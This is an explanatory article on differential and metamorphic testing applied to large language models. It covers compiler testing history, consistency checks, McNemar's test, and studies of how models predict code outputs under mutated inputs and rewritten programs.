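# Differential and metamorphic testing of large language models

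## Testing without knowing the right answer

Differential testing and metamorphic testing are ways to find software faults when nobody has written down the correct output. In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job and looks for disagreement. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Both methods go back to 1998 papers about ordinary programs such as compilers and equation solvers. Researchers now apply them to large language models, which generate text using probabilities learned from a vast body of writing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing and language models, few of which predate ChatGPT's release in late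 2022.

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a stored answer or a person who knows the answer. Testers often have no oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two points in a large network. A tester can easily confirm that the route exists and add up its length. But to confirm that no shorter route exists, the tester has to solve the whole problem again, probably with another program that could have its own faults.

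### Two programs, one input

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes several years of work at the computer maker DIGITAL on C compilers, which translate programs written in the language C into instructions that a machine can run. McKeeman's team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version behaved differently from the rest, the team had found a possible bug. If a compiler crashed, they needed no comparison, since "a crash is never the right answer". Most random programs revealed nothing, but a computer could try millions of them while the staff did something else.

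Random strings of characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, so the team generated inputs at seven levels of increasing quality, ending with programs that followed all the rules of C and looked something like real ones. Some of the bugs they found were basic. One compiler reported a syntax error in the legal expression 1 == 1 == 1, and another crashed on the number 1E1000.

Two compilers can also disagree while both are right, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer. Reporting such a disagreement as a fault is a false positive, since the software did nothing wrong. McKeeman dealt with many of these by regenerating every suspicious program with a check inside each arithmetic operation and discarding the program if it broke the standard. Another routine then shortened the remaining programs from 500 or 600 lines to a handful, which often took 10,000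 compilations or more. He also noted that a company replacing an old compiler could run the old and new ones side by side and flag every new result that differed, correct or not. Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe the same arrangement at Google in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, with two versions of a program run on the same input.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the clearest reasoning behind differential testing. Its program generator, Csmith, found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs over three years. Suppose several programs implement the same specification and are deterministic, so each always gives the same output for the same input. On any valid input with a single correct result, they must all agree, and if two of them differ, at least one is faulty. With three or more programs, the tester can use a vote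 to guess which one is wrong. The argument requires test programs with only one possible meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined and 52 that it leaves unspecified.

The majority output can still be wrong. If every compiler made the same mistake, the test would miss it, which Yang and colleagues call an inherent limitation. In practice, they never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, and they attribute this to how differently compilers work internally. Language models trained on much the same text may well share errors, so agreement among most models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among most compilers.

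### One program, two inputs

In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a use for tests that a program had passed, which testers usually put aside as uninformative. They suggested assuming that the program was faulty anyway and using the input and output of a passed test to design another test that might expose the fault.

One of their examples is binary search, which looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. They planted an error in the halving step, so that the program skipped one element whenever it moved to the right half. The faulty program still returns the correct position, 6, when it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The rule is then to search for the neighbours of the number just found, which are 18 and 40. The program wrongly reports that neither is in the list.

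The usual textbook illustration is the sine function, which Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, call the prototypical one. A program states that the sine of 12 is −0.5365. Few people could tell whether that is right. But for every number x,

sin(π − x) = sin(x)

so the tester runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and compares the two outputs. Here 12 is the source input and π − 12 the follow-up input. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing either sine. A computer can then draw new values of x at random and repeat the check for as long as anyone cares to pay for.

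A program that returned 0 for every input would pass this check, and so would one that returned twice the true sine. A different relation, sin(x)² + sin(π/2 − x)² = 1, catches both, since the sum is 0 for the first program and 4 for the second. Each relation tests only one property, so testers generally want several.

In general form, let f be the system under test and let x1, …, xn be two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule of the form

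P(x1, …, xn) ⟹ Q(f(x1), …, f(xn))

where P is a condition on the inputs and Q a condition on the outputs. For the sine, P is "x2 = π − x1" and Q is "f(x1) = f(x2)". The rule must come from the task and not from the program: Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, require that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q holds of the true answers. A violation is then a set of inputs that satisfies P while the program's outputs break Q.

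Zheng and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, a single relation over all the inputs and outputs together, because the tester sometimes needs the first output to build the second input. For example, when testing a program that finds the shortest route from x to y, the tester must see the route before choosing a point v on it. The shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must then add up to the distance the program gave for the whole route.

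### Same answer or changed answer

The definition does not require the outputs to be equal. Chen and colleagues gave examples with equal and unequal outputs for a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations must leave the solution unchanged, while swapping two columns of coefficients, which exchanges two of the unknowns, must swap the two corresponding numbers in the solution. Swapping equations exposed a planted fault in one system of three equations. The program solved the system correctly in the original order but reported "no solution" after the swap. Substituting the first solution back into the equations would not have revealed the fault, because that solution was correct.

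*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same distinction to software that processes language, in a testing method called CheckList. CheckList's invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline should not change whether a program classifies the tweet as positive or negative, yet it changed the result from Google's commercial service in 20.8% of test cases. The directional tests make a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make the tweet's rating more positive, but Google's service rated the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. These figures are for systems from late 2019 that have long since been replaced, but both types of test are still in use.

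Same-answer relations cannot detect a model that ignores its input. A model that replies "yes" to every question passes every possible same-answer test, on any subject, because its outputs for any pair of inputs are equal.

*FormInv* (2026) takes mathematical theorems that a model judges correctly in their standard wording and measures how often at least one equivalent rewording makes the model get them wrong. On 43 theorems that every tested model judged correctly in the standard form, the rate ranged from 4.7% (2 theorems) for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% (18 theorems) for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' plain accuracy on these items varied much less, from 87% to 97%. But all the underlying theorems are true, so a model that called every statement true would get a perfect 0%. A low rate is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the model also rejects false statements.

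A changed-answer relation catches a model that always gives the same answer only if it requires the answer to change. Such a model satisfies a one-sided condition like "the verdict must not become more positive", but it fails on a pair of questions whose correct answers differ. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives an example of such a pair, in which one question asks whether the plant genus Marsilea or Brabejum has more individual species and the other asks which has fewer. The two questions differ by one word, and their answers must be opposite. A model that has merely learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more", or that always picks the first name, gets one of them wrong.

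### What a violation proves

A violation of a valid relation proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong. If P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the correct answers, so outputs that violate Q cannot all be correct. With two inputs, the error may be in the answer to the source input, the answer to the follow-up, or both, and the relation alone is not enough to determine which.

Fluri and colleagues used consistency checks to test systems whose answers no human can mark. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Somebody who knows nothing about football can see that a lower figure is a mistake, though not which of the two forecasts to correct. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, on positions with only one legal move. Since the player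 has no choice, the evaluation should be the same before and after the move. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of 400,000 cases and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. The rare large differences are plain errors that a human could not have found by judging the evaluations directly.

A metamorphic test is reliable only if the relation it checks is valid. Validity is easy to ensure for sines and chess rules but much harder for ordinary language, where a rewording meant to preserve the meaning may change it and produce a false positive.

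Agreement proves far less than disagreement. Two equal outputs may both be wrong, just as two compilers that print the same number may share a bug. A passed test rules out only faults that would have broken the tested relation on that input. A thousand passed pairs are therefore some evidence of stability, but their value as evidence of correctness depends on which kinds of error the relation could have caught. As the "yes" model shows, there may be none.

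Many tests of language models transform inputs as metamorphic testing does, even though they have an oracle, as Fluri and colleagues note of earlier work. If the question is what a short program returns, the tester can run the program to get the correct answer. The answer can also come from a template. Ribeiro and colleagues varied the negation, verb and noun in "I didn't love the food", so every resulting sentence is negative by construction. Even the binary search test of 1998 has an oracle, since the tester can read the position of 18 off the list.

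When the right answer is known, the tester can see which output of a pair is wrong and can catch identical mistakes that would satisfy the relation. Transforming the question is still useful because it produces new questions with little effort. The two versions also differ in only one respect, so a difference in the results suggests that this change affected the model. That difference alone does not show why the model failed. A wrong answer to a reworded question could mean that the model had memorised the original, that it found the new wording harder, or that it guessed both times and happened to be right once.

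### When the system under test is a language model

A compiler comes with a version number and a written standard, but a language model is only part of the system being tested. That system also includes the prompt, the settings and any procedure that extracts the final answer from the text, and changing any of these or the model version makes it a different system.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and usually samples from them, so the same question can get different answers. Always choosing the likeliest continuation reduces this variation, but Zheng and colleagues note that some can remain because of details of the underlying hardware and software. The compiler argument assumed deterministic programs, and that premise does not hold here. When a pair of answers breaks a relation, the cause may be the changed input or just chance, so the tester needs to run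 the unchanged input repeatedly to learn how much variation to expect. Randomness weakens any claim that a particular rewording caused a contradiction, but as Fluri and colleagues point out, a model that contradicts itself through randomness alone still should not be trusted with high-stakes decisions.

A model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt even when the task stays the same. *The ICL Consistency Test* (2023) describes two instructions for classifying the sentiment of a sentence. One asks the model to state whether the sentence is positive, negative or neutral, and the other gives the sentence first and then asks for its sentiment. A model could get the same score with both instructions but classify different sentences correctly, so comparing the scores would not reveal its sensitivity to the phrasing.

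Providers can also change a hosted model without announcing it, so two tests run a month apart under the same model name may have been run on different systems. A careful tester records dates and exact version identifiers, and runs both halves of a comparison close together in time.

The tester also has to extract the answer from the output. A sine program returns a number, while a language model may return three paragraphs with a number somewhere in them. If the tester's script picks out the wrong number, it will report a violation that didn't occur. For free text, the tester has to decide whether two differently worded replies count as the same. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes how his group used an automatic similarity score for this, and observes that the score effectively became part of the oracle, so errors in the score become test errors.

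Repairing a language model also differs from repairing a compiler. McKeeman shortened his failing programs so that a developer could find the faulty line in the compiler and fix it. A language model has no such line, but Terragni lists what a team can do instead: rewrite the prompt, filter the outputs, or train the model further, any of which may change answers that used to be right. The computer scientist Tony Hoare once told the DIGITAL team that "you cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time". This is almost literally true of language models, which is a reason to count failures over many items rather than study them one by one.

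### Counting in pairs

Suppose a company tests an old and a new version of its model on the same 1,000 questions. The old version gets 800 right and the new one 850, a gain of 5 percentage points. Comparing the results question by question also shows which questions each version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
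| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version correctly answered 110 questions that the old one got wrong, but it got 60 wrong that the old one had answered correctly. These 60 are called negative flips, and the 5-point gain in the average does little for a customer who relied on those answers. In all, 170 results changed. The two totals alone could not have shown this, because scores of 800 and 850 are compatible with as few as 50 changed results and as many as 350. More than 170 answers may have changed, since the two versions may have given different wrong answers to some of the 90 questions they both got wrong.

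Is the gain more than luck? The standard tool is McNemar's test, which uses only the two cells where the versions differ. With b items lost and c gained, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 110)² / (60 + 110) = 2,500 / 170 ≈ 14.7

The test estimates how often the split would be at least as lopsided as 60 to 110 if each item whose result changed had been equally likely to be a loss or a gain. An even split would be 85 and 85. By chance, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and reach 14.7 about one time in 8,000, so luck in the choice of questions is a poor explanation for the gain. The test ignores the 740 questions that both versions got right and the 90 that both got wrong, because they favour neither version.

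Published work uses slightly different versions of this test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, to correct for treating whole-number counts as a smooth curve. This would lower the result in the example to 14.1. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), on a language model for Yiddish, calculates the probability exactly instead of approximating it, as one would for a run of coin tosses. All these versions assume that the items are independent, so a tester who counts ten variants of one question as ten independent questions will be too sure of the result.

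McNemar's test compares how many answers go from right to wrong with how many go from wrong to right, so it doesn't measure the total amount of change. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to judge whether models keep their answers when the questions change form, and treats a non-significant result as a sign of stability. But the paper also describes a case where this inference fails, in which two sets of answers are each 50% correct and have no answer in common. On 1,000 questions, 500 answers would go from right to wrong and 500 from wrong to right, and the test statistic would be zero. Showing how much changed requires reporting both counts.

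*IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify people, places and the like from hints in personal reminiscences, reports how many answers changed in each direction. GPT-4o answered 35.06% of the items correctly with only an instruction and 41.11% when the prompt also included a few worked examples. With the longer prompt, it correctly answered 400 items it had previously missed, but missed 120 it had previously answered correctly. McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is 149.69, which puts the overall improvement beyond serious doubt.

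## Ten neighbouring inputs for the same program

A programmer who can work out what a function returns on one input can usually do the same for a slightly different input. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether this also holds for language models. They took several hundred short Python functions from a public test set, made ten new inputs for each, and asked 14 models to predict the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 99% of the original questions right but only 80% of the new ones, while most of the other models did about equally well on both. Other results in the paper cast doubt on the obvious explanation, which is that GPT-5.2 had learned the original answers without learning to follow the code.

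### Predicting what a program returns

The functions come from CRUXEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for models that work with code. To build it, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) gave a language model, Code Llama 34B, the name of a standard Python operation on strings, lists or dictionaries, and asked for a short function that used it, along with five inputs. This produced 102,000 functions. The team ran them to get the true outputs and threw out any that were slow, random, prone to crashing or heavy on arithmetic. A good programmer should be able to solve each remaining problem in about a minute without taking notes. The team then picked 800 of the remaining functions at random, each 3 to 13 lines long and paired with one input.

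In output prediction, the model receives a function and an input and must state what the function returns, without running it. One CRUXEval function strips every trailing "a" from a string, then every trailing "e" from what remains. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" and the first step finds nothing to strip. GPT-4 answered "xxxx". GPT-4, the best model that Gu and colleagues tested in early 2024, answered 63% of the questions correctly when it had to reply at once and 82% when it wrote out its steps first (chain of thought).

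Gu and colleagues concede that nobody needs a language model for this job, since a Python interpreter does it perfectly. But they argue that a model that is good at code should be able to follow a few steps of it, as a strong programmer can. Spiess and colleagues add that developers make such predictions whenever they debug. By the time of their study, the best models scored 99% on CRUXEval, so the original questions could no longer distinguish between them.

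### Making the neighbours

The method for making new inputs comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which used it to find bugs in programs written by models. The method, called type-aware mutation, makes a small change to a value based on its type. A whole number goes up or down by one. A string loses a few characters or has some repeated. A list loses an item, repeats one, or has one changed by these same rules.

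The function below is made up, but similar to those in CRUXEval. It takes a list of words and a number, and joins one letter from each word.

```python
def f(words, n):
    out = ""
    for w in words:
        out += w[n]
    return out
```

Python counts positions from 0, so with n = 2 the function takes the third letter of each word.

| Input | Change from the original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ["plum", "fig", "pear"], 2 | (original) | "uga" |
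| ["plum", "fig", "pear"], 1 | number lowered by one | "lie" |
| ["plum", "pear"], 2 | one word removed | "ua" |
| ["plum", "fig", "fig", "pear"], 2 | one word repeated | "ugga" |
| ["plum", "fig", "pepear"], 2 | "pe" repeated inside a word | "ugp" |
| ["plum", "fig", "pear"], 3 | number raised by one | IndexError |

The last neighbour raises an exception because the word "fig" has no fourth letter. In Python, an exception is an error that stops the program unless the code handles it.

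No rule fixes in advance how "lie" must relate to "uga", so testers cannot check the two answers against each other the way they can with the sine function. Spiess and colleagues instead ran every function on every new input and recorded the result. This amounts to differential testing between the model and the Python interpreter, where the interpreter is right by definition. It also avoids the main source of false positives in tests that reword a question, because a neighbouring input is a new question with its own correct answer and does not have to preserve the original meaning.

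The team mutated each original input until they had ten different ones that ran normally. They kept a separate set of inputs that made a program raise an exception or run for more than five seconds. They dropped programs whose functions accept too few inputs to have ten neighbours, which left 684 of the 800. Each model was therefore given 684 original questions and 6,840 new ones. A script extracted the value from each reply and compared it with the recorded one, ignoring differences in spacing or quotation marks. A reply with several answers counted as correct if at least one of them was correct.

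Eleven of the 14 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and fairly small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other three were commercial: GPT-5.2, OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-5 Nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The team used these three through the companies' programming interfaces with default settings, because developers often do the same.

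### Average and strict scores

For each model, Spiess and colleagues report the accuracy on the original inputs, the average accuracy on the neighbours, and the second figure minus the first. They also introduce program-level strict robustness, which is the share of programs on which the model gets every input right:

strict robustness = (1/|P|) Σₚ Πᵢ 1[f(p, xₚ,ᵢ) = yₚ,ᵢ]

Here P is the set of programs, f(p, xₚ,ᵢ) is the model's answer for program p on its i-th neighbour, and yₚ,ᵢ is the recorded output. The term 1[…] equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the product over the ten neighbours is 1 only if all ten answers are right. A program with nine right answers out of ten counts as 0.9 in the average and 0 in the strict score.

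| Model | Original inputs (%) | Neighbours (%) | Difference (points) | Strict robustness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12 | 79.61 | −19.5 | 56.14 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78 | 96.61 | −0.2 | 82.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10 | 99.36 | +0.3 | 97.16 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25 | 65.06 | −2.2 | 33.48 |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.20 | 43.26 | −2.9 | 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.94 | 41.81 | +0.9 | 16.81 |
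| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 12.48 | 12.22 | −0.3 | 1.91 |

The open-weight models ranged from 12.48% to 67.25% on the original inputs and from 12.22% to 65.06% on the neighbours. The table shows the best and worst models.

Mutation can make an input longer, which Spiess and colleagues list as a possible bias of their test. But if the neighbours were much harder than the originals, every model should have scored lower on them. The eleven open-weight models lost only 1.1 points on average, and three of them gained. Gu and colleagues estimate that the choice of questions adds about 1.5 points of noise to a single score on 800 items, so most of these changes are small enough to ignore. The neighbours seem to be about as hard as the originals, so GPT-5.2's loss of 19.5 points needs another explanation.

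Spiess and colleagues argue that a model that truly understands a program should get the output right on all inputs, and they find GPT-5.2's fall from 99% to 56% concerning. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a strict score can never rise as the tester adds inputs. The score means little unless the number of inputs is reported with it. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are scattered at random, it will get ten out of ten on 90% of programs, but a hundred out of a hundred on only 37%. GPT-5 Nano's average accuracy barely changed between the originals and the neighbours, yet its strict score is 14 points lower than either average.

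It is more informative to compare the strict score with what the average alone would predict. Suppose GPT-5.2 had a 79.61% chance of getting each neighbour right, independently of the others. It would then get all ten right on

0.7961¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

or about 10% of programs. At the other extreme, if it got either all or none of each program's neighbours right, the strict score would equal the average, about 80%. The actual figure of 56% is well above 10%, so the errors cluster in particular programs. In round numbers, GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on 384 programs and about 1,395 mistakes on the other 300. That is between four and five mistakes per program, so even on these it got slightly more than half of the neighbours right.

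Errors would cluster like this if some functions are harder than others. Strings may be one source of difficulty. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examines CWM, a model that Meta trained partly on step-by-step records of running programs and that scores 85.0% on CRUXEval. Strings make up 46% of the correct outputs in the benchmark but 73% of the cases where CWM predicted a wrong value. Language models process text in chunks that often span several characters, and Gu and colleagues suspected that this contributed to GPT-4's trouble with simple string tasks. A function that rearranges letters may therefore be difficult on nearly any input.

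A model that fails one input in ten may still understand the function. In some of the failures that Gu and colleagues inspected, GPT-4 had the right idea but joined the strings incorrectly, and people make similar slips. Passing all ten doesn't prove that a model understands the function, because close neighbours may all follow the same path through the code and miss a branch that the model would get wrong.

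The strict score can still help a developer distinguish models with similar average accuracy. Nemotron 7B and Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B have nearly the same accuracy on the neighbours, 43% and 42%, but their strict scores are 4% and 17%. Qwen gets every neighbour right on more programs, while Nemotron's correct answers are spread over more programs. Qwen's success on some of a program's inputs is therefore a better guide to how it will do on the others.

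### Rewritten programs, exceptions and loops

In a second experiment, which partly reproduces *CodeCrash* (2025), Spiess and colleagues kept the original inputs but rewrote the programs without changing what they do. One set of changes included turning "for" loops into "while" loops and inserting code that has no effect. Another replaced names with common but irrelevant ones from 50 popular Python projects. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.24% to 76.40% on the restructured programs and to 75.75% on the renamed ones (p < 0.001 for both drops, McNemar's test). Gemini 3 Pro dropped only to 95.79% and 98.37%, and GPT-5 Nano went from 97.20% to 87.92% and 93.88%.

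The results were most striking for the 834 inputs that raised exceptions. GPT-5.2 named the right exception for only 14.77% of them, compared with 48.56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.95% for GPT-5 Nano. But Gu and colleagues had removed all crashing programs from CRUXEval, so their prompt didn't mention exceptions. The model had to complete a statement with the function's return value, and a program that crashes returns no value. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to give the exception's type and message, with a worked example, GPT-5.2 rose to 80.58%, Gemini to 98.20% and Nano to 88.49%. A further instruction to track every variable's type brought GPT-5.2 to 81.30%.

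Most of the original failure therefore came from the instructions. GPT-5.2 had not always followed them, since even under the original prompt it predicted 83% of the cases in which a program looked up a missing dictionary key. It predicted only 5% of TypeErrors, which occur when a program applies an operation to the wrong kind of value, such as adding a number to a string. These errors made up 358 of the 834 cases. The grading was also somewhat loose, because a reply counted as correct if it contained the exception's name, its message or a word such as "infinite" for a loop that never ends. Even so, the new prompt changed GPT-5.2's score by 66 points, more than three times as much as the new inputs had.

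Finally, the team counted the decisions each program made as it ran. A decision is a check of a condition, including the check on each pass through a loop, so the made-up function above makes three decisions on a list of three words. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 58.54% on runs with at most one decision and 33.65% on runs with more than 27. Accuracy did not fall steadily between these two groups, and its overall correlation with the number of decisions was weak, at −0.129 on a scale from −1 to 1. The group with the most decisions contained only 75 programs, which may have been difficult for other reasons.

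Gemini 3 Pro was the exception. Its correlation was +0.273, so its correct answers tended to come from runs with more decisions. Spiess and colleagues leave this for future work. Gemini made only about 50 mistakes on the roughly 7,500 original and neighbouring inputs, most of them in about 20 programs. A few odd programs with hardly any loops could produce the whole effect, so this is poor evidence that Gemini handles long runs better than short ones.

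### Three models at three default settings

Spiess and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 Nano, a small model from August 2025, beat the December flagship by 17 points on the neighbours. They suggest that Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it less likely to overfit (learn its training examples too exactly). The companies' documentation points to a simpler explanation.

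Many recent models can generate working before they answer, and a setting for reasoning effort controls how much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* and its reference page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, both give the default for GPT-5.2 as "none". For the GPT-5 family, which includes Nano, the default was "medium", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* gives the same default and states that models before GPT-5.1 do not accept "none". Gemini 3 Pro defaulted to "high", according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*.

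At these defaults, GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning, Nano with a medium amount and Gemini with a lot. Their accuracy on the neighbours rose in the same order, from 80% to 97% to 99%. The prompt probably lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy further, because it forbids any information beyond the answer. In its guide, OpenAI recommends that developers who leave the effort at "none" encourage the model to think or outline its steps first. GPT-5.2 instead had to produce each answer in one go, as GPT-4 did when it scored 63%.

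*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) varied the same setting for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a harder set of 1,600 questions about running programs. The model answered 74.8% correctly with high reasoning effort, but with minimal effort it got only 25.2% of the questions it answered right.

Testing at the default settings is reasonable because many developers use the models that way. But the result does not show that GPT-5 Nano follows code better than GPT-5.2 when both models reason.

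### Where the 99% came from

GPT-5.2 answers without reasoning by default, which can explain why it got only about 80% of the neighbouring inputs right. But this makes its 99% on the original inputs harder to explain, because without reasoning the original inputs should be about as hard as their neighbours.

To check whether the longer prompt, with its instructions about exceptions and types, did any harm on ordinary questions, Spiess and colleagues also used it on the inputs that run normally. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro changed by less than half a point. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

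| | CRUXEval's prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 99.12% | 76.17% |
| Neighbouring inputs | 79.61% | 75.98% |

With the longer prompt, GPT-5.2 missed 163 of the 684 original questions instead of 6, and its advantage on the original inputs almost disappeared. Spiess and colleagues found that in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, it now predicted an exception that did not occur. This is about the size of the loss on the neighbours, but if the rate was similar on the originals, it explains only a small part of the 23-point loss there. The researchers say the causes of the remaining errors are unclear.

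GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% in every test on normally running programs except the one that used the original program, input and prompt, where it scored 99%. The original prompt cannot fully explain the higher score, because GPT-5.2 had the same prompt when it scored 79.61% on the neighbouring inputs.

Memorisation is one possible explanation. Gu and colleagues published CRUXEval in January 2024, and OpenAI gives GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff as August 31, 2025, so the questions and answers could have been in its training data. A model that had memorised them would do very well on the exact text and fall back on its real ability as soon as anything changed. But this doesn't fit well with the result on the longer prompt, which still presents the original function and input. A model that remembered the answers should have kept at least some of its advantage there, and GPT-5.2 kept only 0.2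 points.

The other possibility is a difference in configuration. If the original questions with the original prompt were run with reasoning on, or on another version of the model, then 99% would be GPT-5.2's ordinary score under those conditions and 76–80% its score without reasoning. Spiess and colleagues report no such difference. But they give DeepSeek R1 8B, one of the open-weight models, a score of 67.82% on the original programs in their text and 66.13% in their table. They also discuss a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that is missing from both the table and the list of models. So the paper's figures may come from more than one run or more than one selection of programs. A configuration difference seems at least as likely as memorisation, though the published numbers aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

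A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the configuration or memorisation explains the 99%. Someone would rerun the original questions with both prompts, with reasoning off and at medium effort, several times each and close together in time. If the 99% appeared only with reasoning on, the configuration would explain it. If it appeared with reasoning off, and only for the original questions, memorisation would be the better explanation. Gu and colleagues also designed their method of generating and filtering functions to be repeatable. Functions written after a model's training ended would show how well it does on questions it cannot have seen.

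Until somebody does this, the 19.5-point drop is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.2 reasons about code. Under either explanation, the 80% may be what the model scores without reasoning, and the 99% may be the anomaly.

### Longer inputs and newer models

Spiess and colleagues point out that CRUXEval consists of small artificial functions, so its results are weak evidence of how a model would handle the changing data of a large system. They tested only Python, and some of its errors, such as many TypeErrors, may not arise in languages that check types before a program runs. They also warn that the companies may change the hosted models. Newer models have since replaced all three commercial models, and OpenAI's page for GPT-5.2 already describes it as a previous model. The procedure can still be used with any model that can read the code. It needs only a program that runs, a rule for changing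 its inputs and a record of the results.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, applies a similar idea to larger programs and newer models. It uses 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming-contest problems, and gives each a shorter and a longer input while leaving the code unchanged. In one case, the program loops over 5 characters in the shorter input and 1,002 in the longer one. Running the program on each input gives the correct answer. The paper tests seven combinations of model and reasoning-effort setting.

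GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort did best. It correctly answered 93.0% of the questions with shorter inputs and 77.0% of those with longer inputs. When asked for the values of certain variables partway through the loop, it was right 65.5% of the time. Reasoning therefore does not make this kind of prediction reliable when the program performs substantial computation.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* also compares 2,397 pairs of answers about Python programs. Each pair comes from one model given the same code with a shorter and a longer input. With the longer input, 528 answers went from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right, a net loss of 15.9 percentage points. Because the same programs recur across several models, the paper estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole programs, which gives a range of 12.1 to 20.1 points. Among answers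 given with high reasoning effort, 339 went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right, a net loss of 22.8 points. This loss is larger partly because the models without reasoning had fewer right answers to lose.

This test differs from the ten neighbours because the longer inputs are meant to be more demanding. They can also send the program down other branches, involve larger numbers and require longer answers, so the gap does not measure the effect of extra steps alone. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for the model, the kind of question and the amount of data the program held, doubling the number of steps was associated with about 5% higher odds of an error, but the margin of error included no effect. As with the decision counts of Spiess and colleagues, long runs clearly go with more mistakes, but it is not clear that their length is the cause.

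## Rewriting a program without changing what it does

A tester can also keep the input the same and rewrite the program. If the new version returns the same value as the original, a model that can follow the original should be able to follow the new version. Running both versions confirms that their values match and gives the tester the correct answer. GPT-5.2 lost more than 20 points when Spiess and colleagues rewrote programs in this way. The most detailed study used much smaller models and also examined how they explained their answers.

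### Five rewrites of one function

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, applied five rewrites to Python programs. The function below, slightly changed from their example, adds the even numbers in a list and subtracts the odd ones, so it returns 7 for the list 3, 8, 2.

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
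    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total -= n
    return total
```

| Rewrite | What changes in the function | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | `total` becomes a random string such as `uoWIfiQc` | −0.9 |
| Mirroring a comparison | `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2` | −0.8 |
| Swapping branches | the condition becomes `not n % 2 == 0`, and the addition and subtraction trade places | −3.5 |
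| Turning "for" into "while" | a new variable `i` counts positions, and the loop looks up `nums[i]` | −2.1 |
| Unrolling the loop | the "while" loop stops one item early, and a copy of its body handles the last item | −2.7 |

The last column averages the results of six models on two benchmarks. CRUXEval has 800 short functions, and LiveCodeBench has 479 questions about programs that people wrote for programming contests. Each model had at most 8 billion parameters, so it could run on a good home computer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska classed five of them as models for code (CodeGemma, GraniteCode, Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder) and included Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.2 for comparison.

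The scoring was generous because when a model answered wrongly, a script reported the error and prompted it again, for up to five rounds. SemCoder and Mistral could not handle a second round, so they had only one try. For the other four models, a "correct" prediction may be a later guess, made after the script had reported that the earlier ones were wrong.

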